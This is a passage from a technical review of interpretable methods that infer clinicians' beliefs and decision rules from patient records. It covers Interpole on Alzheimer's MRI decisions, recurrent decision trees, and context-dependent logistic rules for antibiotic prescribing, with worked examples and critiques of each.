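The product before the multiplication sign measures how well the beliefs account for the doctor's actions, and the rest measures how well the same $T$ and $O$ account for the patient's results. The true states are not visible, so Hüyük and colleagues use a variant of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden quantities:

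1. Draw starting values for all the parameters at random.
2. With the current values, work out how probable each true state is at each visit, given the patient's whole record.
3. Adjust the parameters a little, in the direction that makes the records more probable on average over those states. A prior distribution on the parameters also has some influence.
4. Repeat until no adjustment helps.

The textbook version finds the best parameters in each round, whereas this one only improves them. Like other procedures of its kind, it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting values can matter. The probabilities in step 2 help fit the model and are based on later visits as well as earlier ones. They differ from the doctor's belief $b_t$, which is based only on what the doctor knew at the time.

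The fitted $T$ and $O$ are a blend of the doctor's own view and the facts. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a fit to the results alone would estimate the real environment, and that including the actions moves the estimates to the most plausible account of how the doctor reasons. But the formula still includes the results. If doctors misjudge a test, one value of $O$ best fits their actions and another best fits the patients' results, so the estimate is a compromise between the two. The method has no setting that controls how much weight each gets.

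The formula also does not determine which state gets which name, because swapping "MCI" and "dementia" throughout the model leaves the probability of the records unchanged. The names must come from the prior or from an analyst who checks which results each fitted state makes likely.

### Why not fit rewards in the same way?

One could replace the means with a reward function and let the probability of each action depend on $q^*(b, a)$, the expected total reward if the doctor takes action $a$ now and decides optimally afterwards. Fitting by small adjustments requires knowing how each parameter affects each action's probability. With rewards, a small change in $T$, $O$ or $R$ alters the best future decisions and therefore $q^*$ at every belief. Finding the effect of that change requires solving another equation over all beliefs, similar to the one that defines $q^*$, so a single adjustment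 is at least as hard as solving a POMDP.

The usual shortcuts in POMDP solvers don't carry over either. These solvers exploit the convexity of the expected immediate reward in the belief, but Hüyük and colleagues give a two-state example in which the corresponding term in the equation for the effects is not convex. Approximate solvers avoid some of the work by considering only a representative subset of beliefs. However, Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the main ones need $T$ and $O$, or at least a simulator, so a joint fit would have to rerun the solver for every candidate $T$ and $O$.

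Interpole computes each belief from the previous one by multiplication, addition and division, and each action's probability from the belief, without having to plan over future outcomes. The computer can therefore trace the effect of every parameter backwards through the visits, as it does when training an RNN. Computation grows roughly with the square of the record's length and, when there are many states, with the cube of the number of states.

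"Intractable" is a little strong for small problems. Hüyük and colleagues fitted competing reward-based models to the three-condition scan task by drawing 1,000 random parameter samples and using an off-the-shelf POMDP solver. They do rule out exact, gradient-based fitting, and that restriction becomes serious as the number of states grows.

### Late diagnoses and uninformative scans

Interpole represents each patient in the ADNI records as a path through the triangle of beliefs. The path of one typical patient with normal functioning stays near the boundary between scanning and not scanning, and that patient had an MRI at about half of the visits. Another patient's path moves from MCI towards dementia, with an MRI at every visit. A third patient had no MRI at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favoured one. After the MRI at the third visit, the model assigned impairment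 a probability close to 1, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the doctor could have known about the impairment 12 months earlier.

They used the third pattern to define late diagnosis. A diagnosis counts as late if a patient had no MRI at a visit where the fitted policy was more likely than not to order one, and a later MRI then led to a diagnosis with at least 90% confidence according to the fitted beliefs. This applied to 6.5% of all patients, or around a hundred people, and to 9.3% of patients over 75.

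The label compares each patient's care with common practice, which may not be good practice. If every clinic ordered scans too late, the fitted policy would learn the delay and flag nobody. The comparison is also uncertain for individual patients, since even an RNN predicts these scans poorly. ADNI scans also follow a study calendar, so some apparent delays may be scheduled gaps or missed appointments.

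One of the clinicians Hüyük and colleagues consulted disputed their account of an example patient. The clinician thought that the worsening dementia rating had revealed the impairment and that the doctor probably ordered the MRI to rule out other causes. This matters for the definition because each observation combines a rating with a scan result, so a jump to 90% confidence at the visit with the late scan may come from the rating rather than the scan.

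Pace and colleagues found a similar share with a decision-tree model. For 6.7% of patients, the model predicted an MRI with 90% certainty at a visit, but the doctor didn't order one until later. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models learned from essentially the same records and both would count a gap in the visit schedule as a delay.

Interpole also estimates how informative a scan was. Because the model includes $T$ and $O$, it can calculate the belief that would have followed from a different result. In the two-state example, a doctor whose belief is 0.77 moves to 0.43 after a negative result, but would have moved to 0.96 after a positive one. A scan can therefore be worthwhile even if the actual result changes the belief little. One ADNI patient had an MRI at every visit, and the third and last seemed redundant. But the ratings suggested impairment, and a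 different scan result could have moved the belief far towards MCI.

Hüyük and colleagues call an MRI uninformative if no possible result, including the actual one, would have changed the belief significantly. They count a change as insignificant if it is at least half a standard deviation below the average change. By this standard, 19% of MRIs were uninformative, rising to 26% among patients who had signs of MCI or dementia from their first visit. Because the threshold depends on the data, some scans are likely to fall below it however useful scanning is. If the changes from actual results followed a bell curve, about 31% of them would fall below it. The 19% is useful for comparing groups of patients but does not measure how many scans a clinic could safely cancel.

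### A biased doctor, simulated

Nobody can check the beliefs fitted to ADNI doctors against the doctors' real beliefs, so Hüyük and colleagues simulated doctors whose beliefs and rules they knew. Each simulated patient is either healthy or ill, with equal probability, and the condition doesn't change. At each step, the doctor can test again or stop and declare the patient healthy or ill. The test misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones.

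In the biased version, the doctor thinks the test misses only 20% of ill patients, and tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative results in a row. Interpole correctly placed the threshold for that declaration at about 90% confidence that the patient is healthy. A rival method, which first estimated the test's true properties and then fitted the same kind of action regions, placed it at about 70%.

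Both figures follow from Bayes' rule. With the doctor's mistaken rate, each negative result multiplies the odds of health by 0.6/0.2 = 3, so two give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability of health. With the true rate, the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and two negative results give odds of only 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An observer who sees only that the doctor stops after two negative results cannot tell whether the doctor is cautious but overrates the test, or is less cautious and understands it.

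| Results so far | Belief in health if the doctor overrates the test | Belief in health if the doctor knows the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 75% | 60% |
| Negative, negative | 90% | 69% |
| Negative, positive, negative | 82% | 60% |

A joint fit can distinguish the two explanations if the data include enough cases with mixed results. If the doctor knows the true rates, a positive result exactly cancels a negative one, so "negative, positive, negative" leads to the same behaviour as a single negative. A doctor who overrates the test gives a negative result more weight than a positive one, so the longer sequence brings that doctor closer to stopping than a single negative does.

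The table below shows results for 1,000 simulated patients. The mismatch columns give a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, in thousandths, where 0 is a perfect match. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Mismatch in beliefs | Mismatch in action probabilities | Error in stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | none to compare | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Environment first, then action regions | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
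| Environment first, then rewards | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| Environment and rewards together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| Interpole | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |

The RNN predicts when the doctor will stop about as well as Interpole does, although its action probabilities are far off. The contrast was even clearer when the simulated doctor had no bias. The stopping errors of all five methods were between 5.4 and 6.4, too close to distinguish given their uncertainty, but the mismatch in beliefs was 0.6 for Interpole and between 26 and 43 for the methods that estimated the environment. Good predictions of behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right beliefs.

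The test favoured Interpole because the simulated doctor followed the model's own formulas. In the biased case, the researchers also gave the method the correct $T$, $\eta$ and starting belief $b_1$. They supplied $b_1$ because, during training, different combinations of $b_1$ and $O$ had produced the same behaviour. With real doctors, nobody can supply these values, and the 90% threshold might be much harder to recover.

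### Different explanations for the same actions

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. The simulated doctor's threshold is identifiable only with further information or assumptions, and this difficulty is general. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers who infer preferences from choices have long known that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes this as one of the central challenges of reward inference.

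Mistaken beliefs and inconsistent plans can also explain behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that assumes consistent choices would infer that this person simply likes smoking. The paper's method infers preferences, false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards together, but the paper finds that a few actions often fit more than one explanation. People who were shown the same actions also gave several explanations.

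Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a stronger result for a simple setting. A person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and an observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose the person mistakes half of all failures for successes, so an option that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time. The observer cannot distinguish this person from an unbiased one whose option does succeed 70% of the time, however many choices the observer sees, if both people start with the same expectations and use the same rule for choosing.

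Medical records are better than that because they include the test results the doctor saw. The proof applies more directly to whatever the record leaves out. Biechy and colleagues also show that an intervention can expose confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already thinks. If the observer makes an option that the person strongly favours fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it but a biased person will not. The same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception like the one in the example. Running it on patients would be unethical, so researchers would have to give doctors invented cases instead.

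The explanation matters when something is about to change, but an analyst who only wants to predict the next scan can ignore it. Suppose a clinic tells the simulated doctor that the test misses 40% of ill patients. A doctor who insists on 90% confidence would now need six more negative results than positive ones before declaring a patient healthy (five give only 88%), while a doctor content with 70% would carry on as before. Economists try to recover preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite a study that predicted the effects of cutting Denmark's high tax on new cars, although the tax had varied little in the past.

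Behaviour alone cannot determine the explanation, so the analyst has to assume part of it. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), the analyst explicitly fixes the parts of the model that represent how decisions ought to work, such as the costs of tests and errors, and estimates only the departures from that standard. In the main example, the departures are how flexibly a doctor chooses actions, how optimistic the doctor is about the world, and how readily the doctor changes beliefs.

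In one simulation, two doctors both declare a patient ill after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for three. One reads too much into each test, and the other reads the tests correctly but needs less evidence. The richer model distinguished the two doctors, but ordinary reward inference gave almost the same answer for both, estimating the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 and 2.6 times the reward for a right one (the true ratio was 3.6).

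On ADNI, Jarrett and colleagues estimated that doctors were close to neutral about patients over 75, women and carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and more optimistic across all patients. The estimate depends on the chosen standard, which assigns a penalty of 1 to an MRI and a reward of 2.5 to reaching 90% certainty. With a different penalty for a scan, the same records could yield a different estimate. Jarrett and colleagues present the results as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not an account of what happens in a clinician's head, and leave open how far such models are identifiable. Hüyük and colleagues likewise avoid claiming that Interpole finds a doctor's real intentions.

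### Must someone know the states in advance?

Pace and colleagues consider Interpole restrictive because it assumes that the analyst knows the states and that there are few of them. Hüyük and colleagues argue that they need only the states doctors use in their own reasoning, not the true states of the world, which may be impossible to discover. The medical literature often makes the doctors' states clear. For example, models with a few named states are common for dementia and cancer screening.

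The reply works well when the decision concerns those states, but the decision to order a scan may not. The clinician who disputed the late diagnosis noted that, under international guidelines, an MRI is meant to rule out causes of impairment that are not degenerative or that need surgery. Interpole's three states include no such cause. If doctors order scans because they suspect one, the model has to attribute the decision to beliefs about MCI and dementia. Another clinician objected that cognitive function is a continuum and that the three labels are only points along it.

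The size limit arises because the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of states. With three states, two actions and 12 observations, Interpole has about 50 free parameters, after excluding impossible combinations such as a scan result without a scan. A patient who may have any combination of ten illnesses has 1,024 possible states, and $T$ alone would then need about two million parameters. No one could read or estimate that many without further assumptions, such as that the illnesses develop independently.

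A decision may also depend on something other than the patient's condition. Pace and colleagues simulated a clinic that treats anyone with a positive result in the last three tests, the rule from the previous section, and added ten irrelevant measurements. Interpole's memory holds only a belief about disease, so, as expected, it failed to find the rule. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.99 for Pace and colleagues' trees.

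Interpole's form could represent this rule if the analyst instead chose the states "positive now", "last positive one visit ago", "two visits ago" and "longer ago". Each state would produce only one kind of result, so the belief would always be certain and the model would reduce to a small state machine, a special case that Hüyük and colleagues mention. But the analyst would have to guess the rule before they could name those four states.

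Language models may help propose the states. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a language model to guide the writing of a POMDP as a computer program, and *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) learns $T$, $O$, the rewards and the starting probabilities from records that don't show the states. Both estimate how the world works in order to plan good actions. Someone auditing a biased doctor would still need a separate estimate of what the doctor believes.

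### Can a reader trace a result to a decision?

Pace and colleagues overstate a real disadvantage when they say that a policy resting only on disease beliefs cannot identify how different observations affect treatment. The effect is contained in $O$ and is easy to extract in the two-state example, where a positive result multiplies the odds of impairment by 8 and a negative one multiplies them by 0.22. An analyst could print a table of similar figures for the 12 observations in the scan task.

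Still, a decision tree is more direct, since it can contain the rule that a doctor orders another MRI if the last one showed a small hippocampus. With Interpole, the reader must work out how far that result shifts the belief, which depends on the previous belief, and then whether the shift crosses the boundary. The graph of a patient's path doesn't show this calculation, so a clinician may understand the path without knowing why it changed direction.

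### What straight boundaries can express

Pace and colleagues also claim that Interpole cannot represent doctors who scan patients with MCI but stop once they have diagnosed dementia, because this "requires discontinuous action regions". But the regions don't have to be discontinuous. The three conditions are the corners of a triangle, and a straight line can separate the MCI corner from the other two, which leaves the normal and dementia corners in a single connected region.

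Suppose the means are (0, 1, 0) for "scan" and (½, 0, ½) for "no scan", with the states in the order normal, MCI, dementia. Comparing squared distances then shows that a scan is more likely than not when the probability of MCI exceeds one half. With $\eta = 1$, the probability of a scan is 0.82 for a patient who certainly has MCI and 0.18 for one who is certainly normal or certainly has dementia.

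With two actions, Interpole cannot express a policy of scanning only while the diagnosis is uncertain. "No scan" would have to be the likelier choice at all three corners of the triangle, where the diagnosis is certain. The region in which an action is likelier is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of the beliefs in it. A region that contains all three corners therefore fills the triangle, so a scan is never the likelier choice. This is easier to see with only two states, because one cut cannot separate the middle of a line from both of its ends.

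A larger set of actions solves this problem. In the simulation of the biased doctor, "test again" occupies the middle of the range because the doctor can stop for two different reasons, to declare the patient healthy or to declare them ill. The scan task records only whether a doctor ordered an MRI, so it groups patients the doctor considers well with patients whose diagnosis is settled.

The policy that Hüyük and colleagues fitted to ADNI seems to favour scans for patients approaching dementia, while the trees of Pace and colleagues stop scanning after a diagnosis. The shape of the regions cannot explain the difference, because a line around the MCI corner was available. The two methods may have fitted different patterns in data that predict scans poorly.

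### Learning named factors from hindsight

Some systems have access to the true state during training but not in use. A simulator always contains this state, and engineers can fit a robot with extra sensors for practice runs. Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this information in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning* to give a neural network readable internal quantities.

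They divide the policy into two networks. One estimates the state, such as a cart's position and speed, from a short sequence of images. The other chooses an action from that estimate. Both train together on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{S},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ penalises poor rewards, $\mathcal{L}_{S}$ penalises errors in the estimated state, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The action network always receives estimates, never the true state, so it learns to cope with their errors. If the named variables leave out something useful, the designer can add $K$ unnamed numbers, which train on rewards alone. A larger $K$ means a more flexible policy with more content that nobody can read.

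The tests used six versions of standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. With $K = 0$, the method usually learned faster than networks that went directly from images to actions. In Acrobot, where the policy must swing up a two-part arm, it did about as well as a policy that saw the true state. Unnamed numbers rarely helped, except in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In that task, the direct network matched the policy that saw the true state. The fully named version did noticeably worse, but adding two unnamed numbers improved it.

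Training the parts separately usually worked less well. A policy trained on true states and then run on estimates nearly always did poorly, because its training had not included the estimates' errors. Learning the estimates first and then the policy worked in Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) and in one version of the cart task, but mostly fell short elsewhere.

Lanier and colleagues measure interpretability by how closely a model's internal numbers match the true state. In the main cart task, the average squared error was 0.20 for their method and 56 for a direct network with the same number of internal values. In Acrobot, the figures were 0.78 and 16,260. This comparison favors their method because nothing required the direct network to store position in the first slot or to use the same units. It might contain the same information in a different form. A fairer test would first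 find the best translation of its numbers into the named variables.

The result is also less transparent than Interpole in two ways. The action network is still a deep neural network, so a reader can see what it responds to but not how it produces an action. The state estimate is a single best guess, with no indication of how likely it is to be right.

In medicine, a diagnosis confirmed years later could provide labels of this kind. These labels would describe the patient's real condition, so they would suit a system designed to choose good treatments. But a model of a doctor's past decisions needs the doctor's beliefs at the time, including the mistaken ones, and later diagnoses do not record those.

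## Can trees and linear rules carry a history?

Unlike Interpole, two other designs state each decision as a rule over observed variables, such as the latest rating, and let the patient's history change that rule. In a decision tree the history changes the thresholds, and in a linear rule it changes the weights. Both designs still need a memory of that history, and the memory is the hardest part of either model to interpret.

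### A tree with a memory

The method of Pace and colleagues, Poetree, uses the same decision tree at every visit. Its inputs are the latest observation $o_t$, which the doctor sees just before acting, and a memory vector $m_t$. At each branching point, or gate, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

$$p_n = \sigma(w_n \cdot o_t + v_n \cdot m_t + b_n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

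Training sets the weights $w_n$ and $v_n$ and the offset $b_n$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. An ordinary tree sends each patient down a single path, but this soft decision tree gives every path some probability, the product of the gate probabilities along it. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the output, so the tree can be trained by gradual adjustment, like a neural network. Every patient also contributes a little to training every gate, which may help when there are only a few thousand patients.

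Each end point, or leaf, contains a probability for each action, a memory vector for the next visit and a prediction of the next observation. The model takes its action and its next memory from the most probable leaf.

On the scan task, the memory vector has eight unlabelled numbers. In the basic version, a given leaf always passes on the same vector, so the memory can take only as many values as the tree has leaves, plus a starting value. A reader can therefore replace the eight numbers with a label such as "ended in leaf 3 last time". The trees for this task are about three levels deep on average, which allows roughly ten leaves. The reader still has to find out which histories end in leaf 3, but this is much easier than decoding a vector that can take any value, as in a small RNN.

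The clinic that treats anyone with a positive result in the last three tests shows how this works. A tree with four leaves and a single memory number, starting at 0, can follow the rule exactly:

| Leaf | Today's test | Memory on arrival | Decision | Memory passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | any | treat | 0.9 |
| 2 | negative | above 0.7 | treat | 0.5 |
| 3 | negative | 0.25 to 0.7 | treat | 0 |
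| 4 | negative | below 0.25 | don't treat | 0 |

After a positive test, consecutive negative tests move the patient through leaves 2, 3 and 4 in turn, so treatment stops at the third negative. The numbers 0.9 and 0.5 are arbitrary, but the table shows what they mean.

### Growing the tree

Pace and colleagues train the tree to give high probability to the recorded actions. For one visit, the quantity to minimise is

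$$L = -\sum_{l} P_l \, \log \hat{\pi}_l(a_t),$$

where $P_l$ is the probability of reaching leaf $l$ and $\hat{\pi}_l(a_t)$ is the probability that this leaf gives to the doctor's actual choice.

Training starts with a shallow tree. The algorithm splits one leaf into two, adjusts the new parts, and keeps the split only if predictions improve on patients held out of training. When no split helps, it adjusts the whole tree once more and removes branches that few patients reach. The grown trees had about 40% fewer parameters than full trees of the same depth, and halving the data made them shallower. Some training runs had to start again because they did not improve.

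Training can also start from an existing guideline. Pace and colleagues, with a doctor's help, turned a published guideline on Alzheimer's diagnosis into a starting tree, which cut training time by about 30%.

Two further terms in the training formula concern the predicted next observation. The first penalises errors in the prediction, and the second penalises predictions that would lead to a different action than the real observation does. It is safer to read the predictions as the model's own forecast than as the course of illness that the doctor expects, which is how Pace and colleagues describe them, because the first term compares them with what happened to the patient, not with anything the doctor thought. Pace and colleagues use the predictions to find scans whose results were foreseeable.

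### Three patients on the scan task

Pace and colleagues explain their fitted tree with three typical patients.

Patient A is healthy, with a normal rating and an average-sized hippocampus on the first scan. The tree predicts no more scans but allows for one if the patient later shows signs of impairment.

Patient B begins with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and declines. The hippocampus is small at every visit, and the rating is questionable until the last visit, when it becomes severe. While the rating is below severe, the tree predicts another scan to monitor the disease. By the next visit, the memory has altered the rule, so a change in the rating can now lead to a scan even if the previous scan showed an acceptable volume.

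Patient C has a severe rating and a small hippocampus from the start. The diagnosis is already clear, so the tree predicts no scan, and the memory keeps that prediction at later visits unless the patient unexpectedly recovers.

The leaves also show how confident each prediction is. Confidence rises over time for B and C as their diagnoses become clearer. It stays low for A, which Pace and colleagues attribute to differences in how doctors handle healthy patients. They note that the tree resembles the published guideline, which ends investigation once the diagnosis is confirmed. The resemblance is encouraging, although many of these scans were done on the study's schedule.

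### What the drawn tree leaves out

The tree in these examples is a simplified version of the trained one. A trained gate adds up every observed variable and every memory number, which nobody can read at a glance, so Pace and colleagues simplify it in three steps. They first fold the memory into the offset, which gives a separate tree for each patient and visit:

$$b'_n = b_n + v_n \cdot m_t.$$

Then they keep only the observed variable with the largest weight, so the gate becomes a threshold on that variable. Finally, they delete branches that fewer than 5% of cases reach, including impossible ones that require a small hippocampus at one gate and rule it out at the next.

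An invented gate shows what this does. Suppose the score inside the sigmoid is

$$-1 + 2.0\,(\text{questionable rating}) + 1.6\,(\text{small hippocampus}) + 1.5\, m,$$

where the first two variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simplified gate keeps only the rating. When $m = 0$, it sends patients right if their rating is questionable. With $m = 0.8$ the offset rises to 0.2, so everyone goes right, and with $m = -0.8$ it falls to −2.2 and everyone goes left. The memory has switched the question off, and the drawing is simpler for it. But take a patient with $m = 0$, a normal rating and a small hippocampus. The full gate has a score of 0.6 and sends this patient right with probability 0.65, while the simplified gate sends the same patient left. The drawing then gives the wrong reason, and perhaps the wrong action.

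On the scan task, simplifying the tree reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.59. The published score of 0.62 is for the full tree, although the readable picture shows the simplified one. Pace and colleagues also made the two versions perform equally well by penalising extra weights increasingly heavily during training, but both then had an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. When Matsson and colleagues tested recurrent trees on their own data, simplification reduced performance so much that they scored the trees without it.

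Simplifying a tree after training undermines the claim that it is transparent by design. The simplified tree is an approximation, so, like a post-hoc explanation, it can disagree with the original model. This drawback is smaller for a simplified tree, because it keeps the original's structure and anyone can run both and list the patients on whom they disagree.

### Why disease beliefs miss the three-test rule

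The simulated three-test clinic, where the tree's AUROC was 0.99 and Interpole's 0.84, had 1,000 patients and nine visits. Four in five patients began ill, each treatment cured an ill patient 40% of the time, and nothing else changed a patient's condition. The test had a 5% false-alarm rate and "99% precision", which probably means that it detected 99% of ill patients. On that reading, Bayes' rule gives:

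| Results so far | Probability of illness | Clinic's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 4% | don't treat |
| Positive | 99% | treat |
| Positive, negative | 1.5% | treat |
| Positive, then two negatives | 0.01% | treat |
| Positive, then three negatives | under 0.0001% | don't treat |

The clinic treats people who are almost certainly well but does not treat a new patient with a 4% chance of illness. No threshold on an accurate belief about illness can separate these cases. The clinic's rule makes sense if, as Pace and colleagues assume, treatment has to continue for a while after symptoms end.

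Interpole's beliefs can be inaccurate, and some inaccurate beliefs would reproduce the rule. For example, a doctor might think that the test never gives a false alarm, that it detects only 20% of ill patients, and that 40% of ill patients recover between visits. One positive result raises this doctor's belief to 100%, and the next three negatives lower it to 55%, 28% and 14%. If the starting belief is low and the doctor treats above 20%, the belief effectively counts visits since the last positive result. But Interpole fits the same $T$ and $O$ to the patients' results, and a 20% detection rate fits those results very badly because the test finds nearly every case. The fit must also account for the ten irrelevant measurements, which a tree's gates can ignore. The tree did better because its memory didn't have to track the disease.

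That freedom had a price in readability. Four leaves with fixed memories are enough to express the rule, but Pace and colleagues found it hard to train such a tree. They let each leaf compute the next memory from the previous one instead:

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh(\theta_l + R_l\, m_t),$$

where $\theta_l$ is a vector, $R_l$ is a table of weights, and $\tanh$ keeps each number between −1 and 1. The same leaf can now pass on different memories, so its label no longer identifies the memory. On the scan task this kind of leaf raised the number of parameters from about 130 to over 500 without improving accuracy. The score of 0.99 therefore comes from a less readable memory than the rule requires. Li and colleagues saw something similar with compact memories, which trained much more reliably when they had more states than the task needed.

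### Trees that need no simplifying

A more recent design avoids the simplification step. Marton and Schneider (2025), in *Decision Trees That Remember*, train a tree whose gates each test one variable from the start, either an observed quantity or a number in memory. Hard yes-no tests normally rule out gradual adjustment, because a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing. Their method uses the hard test to make predictions and a smooth substitute to work out the adjustments. Each leaf gives an output and either leaves a memory number alone or adds to it:

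$$m_t = m_{t-1} + G \tanh(W o_t), \qquad G = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

In one task, a sequence starts with a number between −0.5 and 0.5, followed by values close to zero and then a trigger value of 1. When the trigger arrives, the model must report whether the first number was positive or negative. One fitted tree has a single memory number, which starts at zero. If the memory is between −0.23 and 0.13, the tree multiplies the input by 37.63, applies $\tanh$ and adds the result to the memory. A first input of 0.1 takes the memory to almost 1, which is outside that range, so the later values can't change it. At the trigger, the tree checks whether the memory is below −0.23.

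This memory is readable enough to show where the tree could fail. About one sequence in a hundred starts with an input between about −0.006 and 0.003, which is too small to push the memory out of the range, so the noise that follows could overwrite it.

Larger versions of the tree, with five memory numbers, scored 100% on all five of Marton and Schneider's tasks, as did an RNN. The tasks are artificial, and most have delays of three to seven steps. The trees had 26 nodes on average, although a tree with about three tests can solve the sign task. These results don't show whether such trees would work on noisy patient records or stay small enough to read.

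### A network that writes linear rules

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, divide the work differently. An RNN reads the past but does not choose the action. It writes the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted variables and turns the total into a probability. The regression then makes the decision from the latest observation:

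$$\theta_t = g(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad P(a_t = 1 \mid h_t) = \sigma(\theta_t \cdot o_t).$$

Here $g$ is the RNN, and $\theta_t$ includes an intercept, which sets the probability when every variable is at its average. The lasso, a penalty on the size of the coefficients, pushes unimportant ones towards zero.

For example, suppose the decision is whether to give antibiotics today (the numbers are invented). For a patient who had them yesterday, the network outputs an intercept of 2, a weight of 0.2 for temperature and a weight of −0.5 for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. For a patient who did not, it outputs an intercept of −2 and weights of 0.6 and 0. Both patients now have a temperature one standard deviation above average and creatinine two above. The totals, which a doctor can check by hand, are $2 + 0.2 - 1.0 = 1.2$ for the first patient and $-2 + 0.6 =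 -1.4$ for the second, giving probabilities of treatment of 0.77 and 0.20.

In each Poetree gate, memory only adds to the offset and never changes the weight of an observed variable, which Deuschel and colleagues criticise. The tree as a whole is more flexible than this suggests, because a gate that depends mostly on memory can send patients into different parts of the tree, where different variables matter. Deuschel and colleagues' own method can reverse the direction of a variable's effect in one step. In one of their simulations, a low reading leads to action if the previous one was also low and to inaction if the previous one was high, and the method recovered both versions of the rule.

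### What it found about antibiotics

Deuschel and colleagues applied the method to 4,195 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The task is to predict each day whether doctors will prescribe antibiotics, using seven measurements from the day before.

The fitted rules fell into three groups. One was the single rule shared by all patients on the first day, when they had no history to distinguish them. The other two divided almost entirely by whether the patient had received antibiotics the previous day. They differed most in the intercept, which was positive after a prescription and negative otherwise. Treatment therefore tended to continue once it had begun, which fits guidelines that seldom recommend courses shorter than five days.

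Creatinine affected prescribing differently depending on whether patients were already on antibiotics. For those who were, a high level made another dose less likely. Antibiotics can harm the kidneys, so Deuschel and colleagues infer that doctors' attention shifts from fighting the infection to limiting side effects. Earlier work had identified temperature and white blood cell count as the main reasons for prescribing. The new model suggests that the weight given to temperature also depends on whether treatment has started.

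The creatinine explanation is plausible, and a clinician could have predicted it. Other explanations have weaker support. High potassium was associated with starting antibiotics, and the explanation offered is that infections can lower sodium, a related salt. The claim that the model recognises patients who had to stop treatment because of very high creatinine is based on seven training observations. Clear coefficients make it easy to find a medical reason for any pattern, even one that arose by chance.

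### Can gradients recover the same rules?

An ordinary RNN also contains a linear rule of sorts. If an analyst changes today's temperature slightly and measures how much the output changes, the ratio of the output change to the temperature change works like a coefficient. This ratio is the gradient, and many post-hoc methods rely on something close to it. Deuschel and colleagues tested whether gradients work as well as coefficients that the model outputs explicitly.

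They simulated 200 sequences of 15 steps in which the true coefficient was known:

$$\theta_t = o_{t-4}\,(2a_{t-4} - 1) + \frac{t}{15}.$$

The weight on the current observation thus depends on what happened four steps earlier, reversing sign if no action followed, and it grows with time. Across different noise levels, delays and amounts of data, the explicit coefficients generally matched the true ones more closely than the RNN's gradients did, and the action probabilities were also more accurate.

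The simulated decisions had exactly the form that the method assumes, which gave the method an advantage, as Interpole had with its simulated doctor. The gradient may also be a poor substitute for a coefficient. A gradient of the predicted probability shrinks towards zero whenever the decision is nearly certain. With a true coefficient of 3 and an observation of 2, the probability is 0.998 and its gradient is 0.007. The experiment supports writing the coefficients explicitly when decisions are roughly linear in the current observation, but it doesn't show that gradients would mislead in general.

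### Adding up the past

The basic version shows how today's measurements affect the decision but not how last week's did. Deuschel and colleagues therefore built a second version, which they call global. It adds a term $\mu_t$ that accumulates past observations and actions:

$$\log \frac{P(a_t = 1 \mid h_t)}{P(a_t = 0 \mid h_t)} = \theta_t \cdot o_t + \mu_t, \qquad \mu_t = \alpha\, \beta_{t-1} \cdot [o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}] + (1 - \alpha)\, \mu_{t-1}.$$

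A second network writes the coefficients $\beta$ from the earlier record, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Replacing $\mu_{t-1}$ with its own formula, and repeating the step back to the first visit, turns the right-hand side into a sum:

$$\theta_t \cdot o_t + \alpha\, \beta_{t-1} \cdot [o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}] + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, \beta_{t-2} \cdot [o_{t-2}, a_{t-2}] + \cdots$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, the factors on the past terms are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A reader can see, for example, that yesterday's prescription added 1.1 to the log-odds and Monday's fever added 0.2.

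The sum accounts exactly for one prediction, but it doesn't show what the prediction would have been with a different history. If Monday's fever had not happened, its own term would disappear, but the networks would also have produced different coefficients for every later day. The 0.2 is therefore not the full effect of the fever, and the rest is inside the networks. The name is also misleading by Saulières's definition, under which a global explanation describes the whole policy. This version covers the whole history of one patient, and another patient gets a different sum.

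### Explaining a case by its likeness to others

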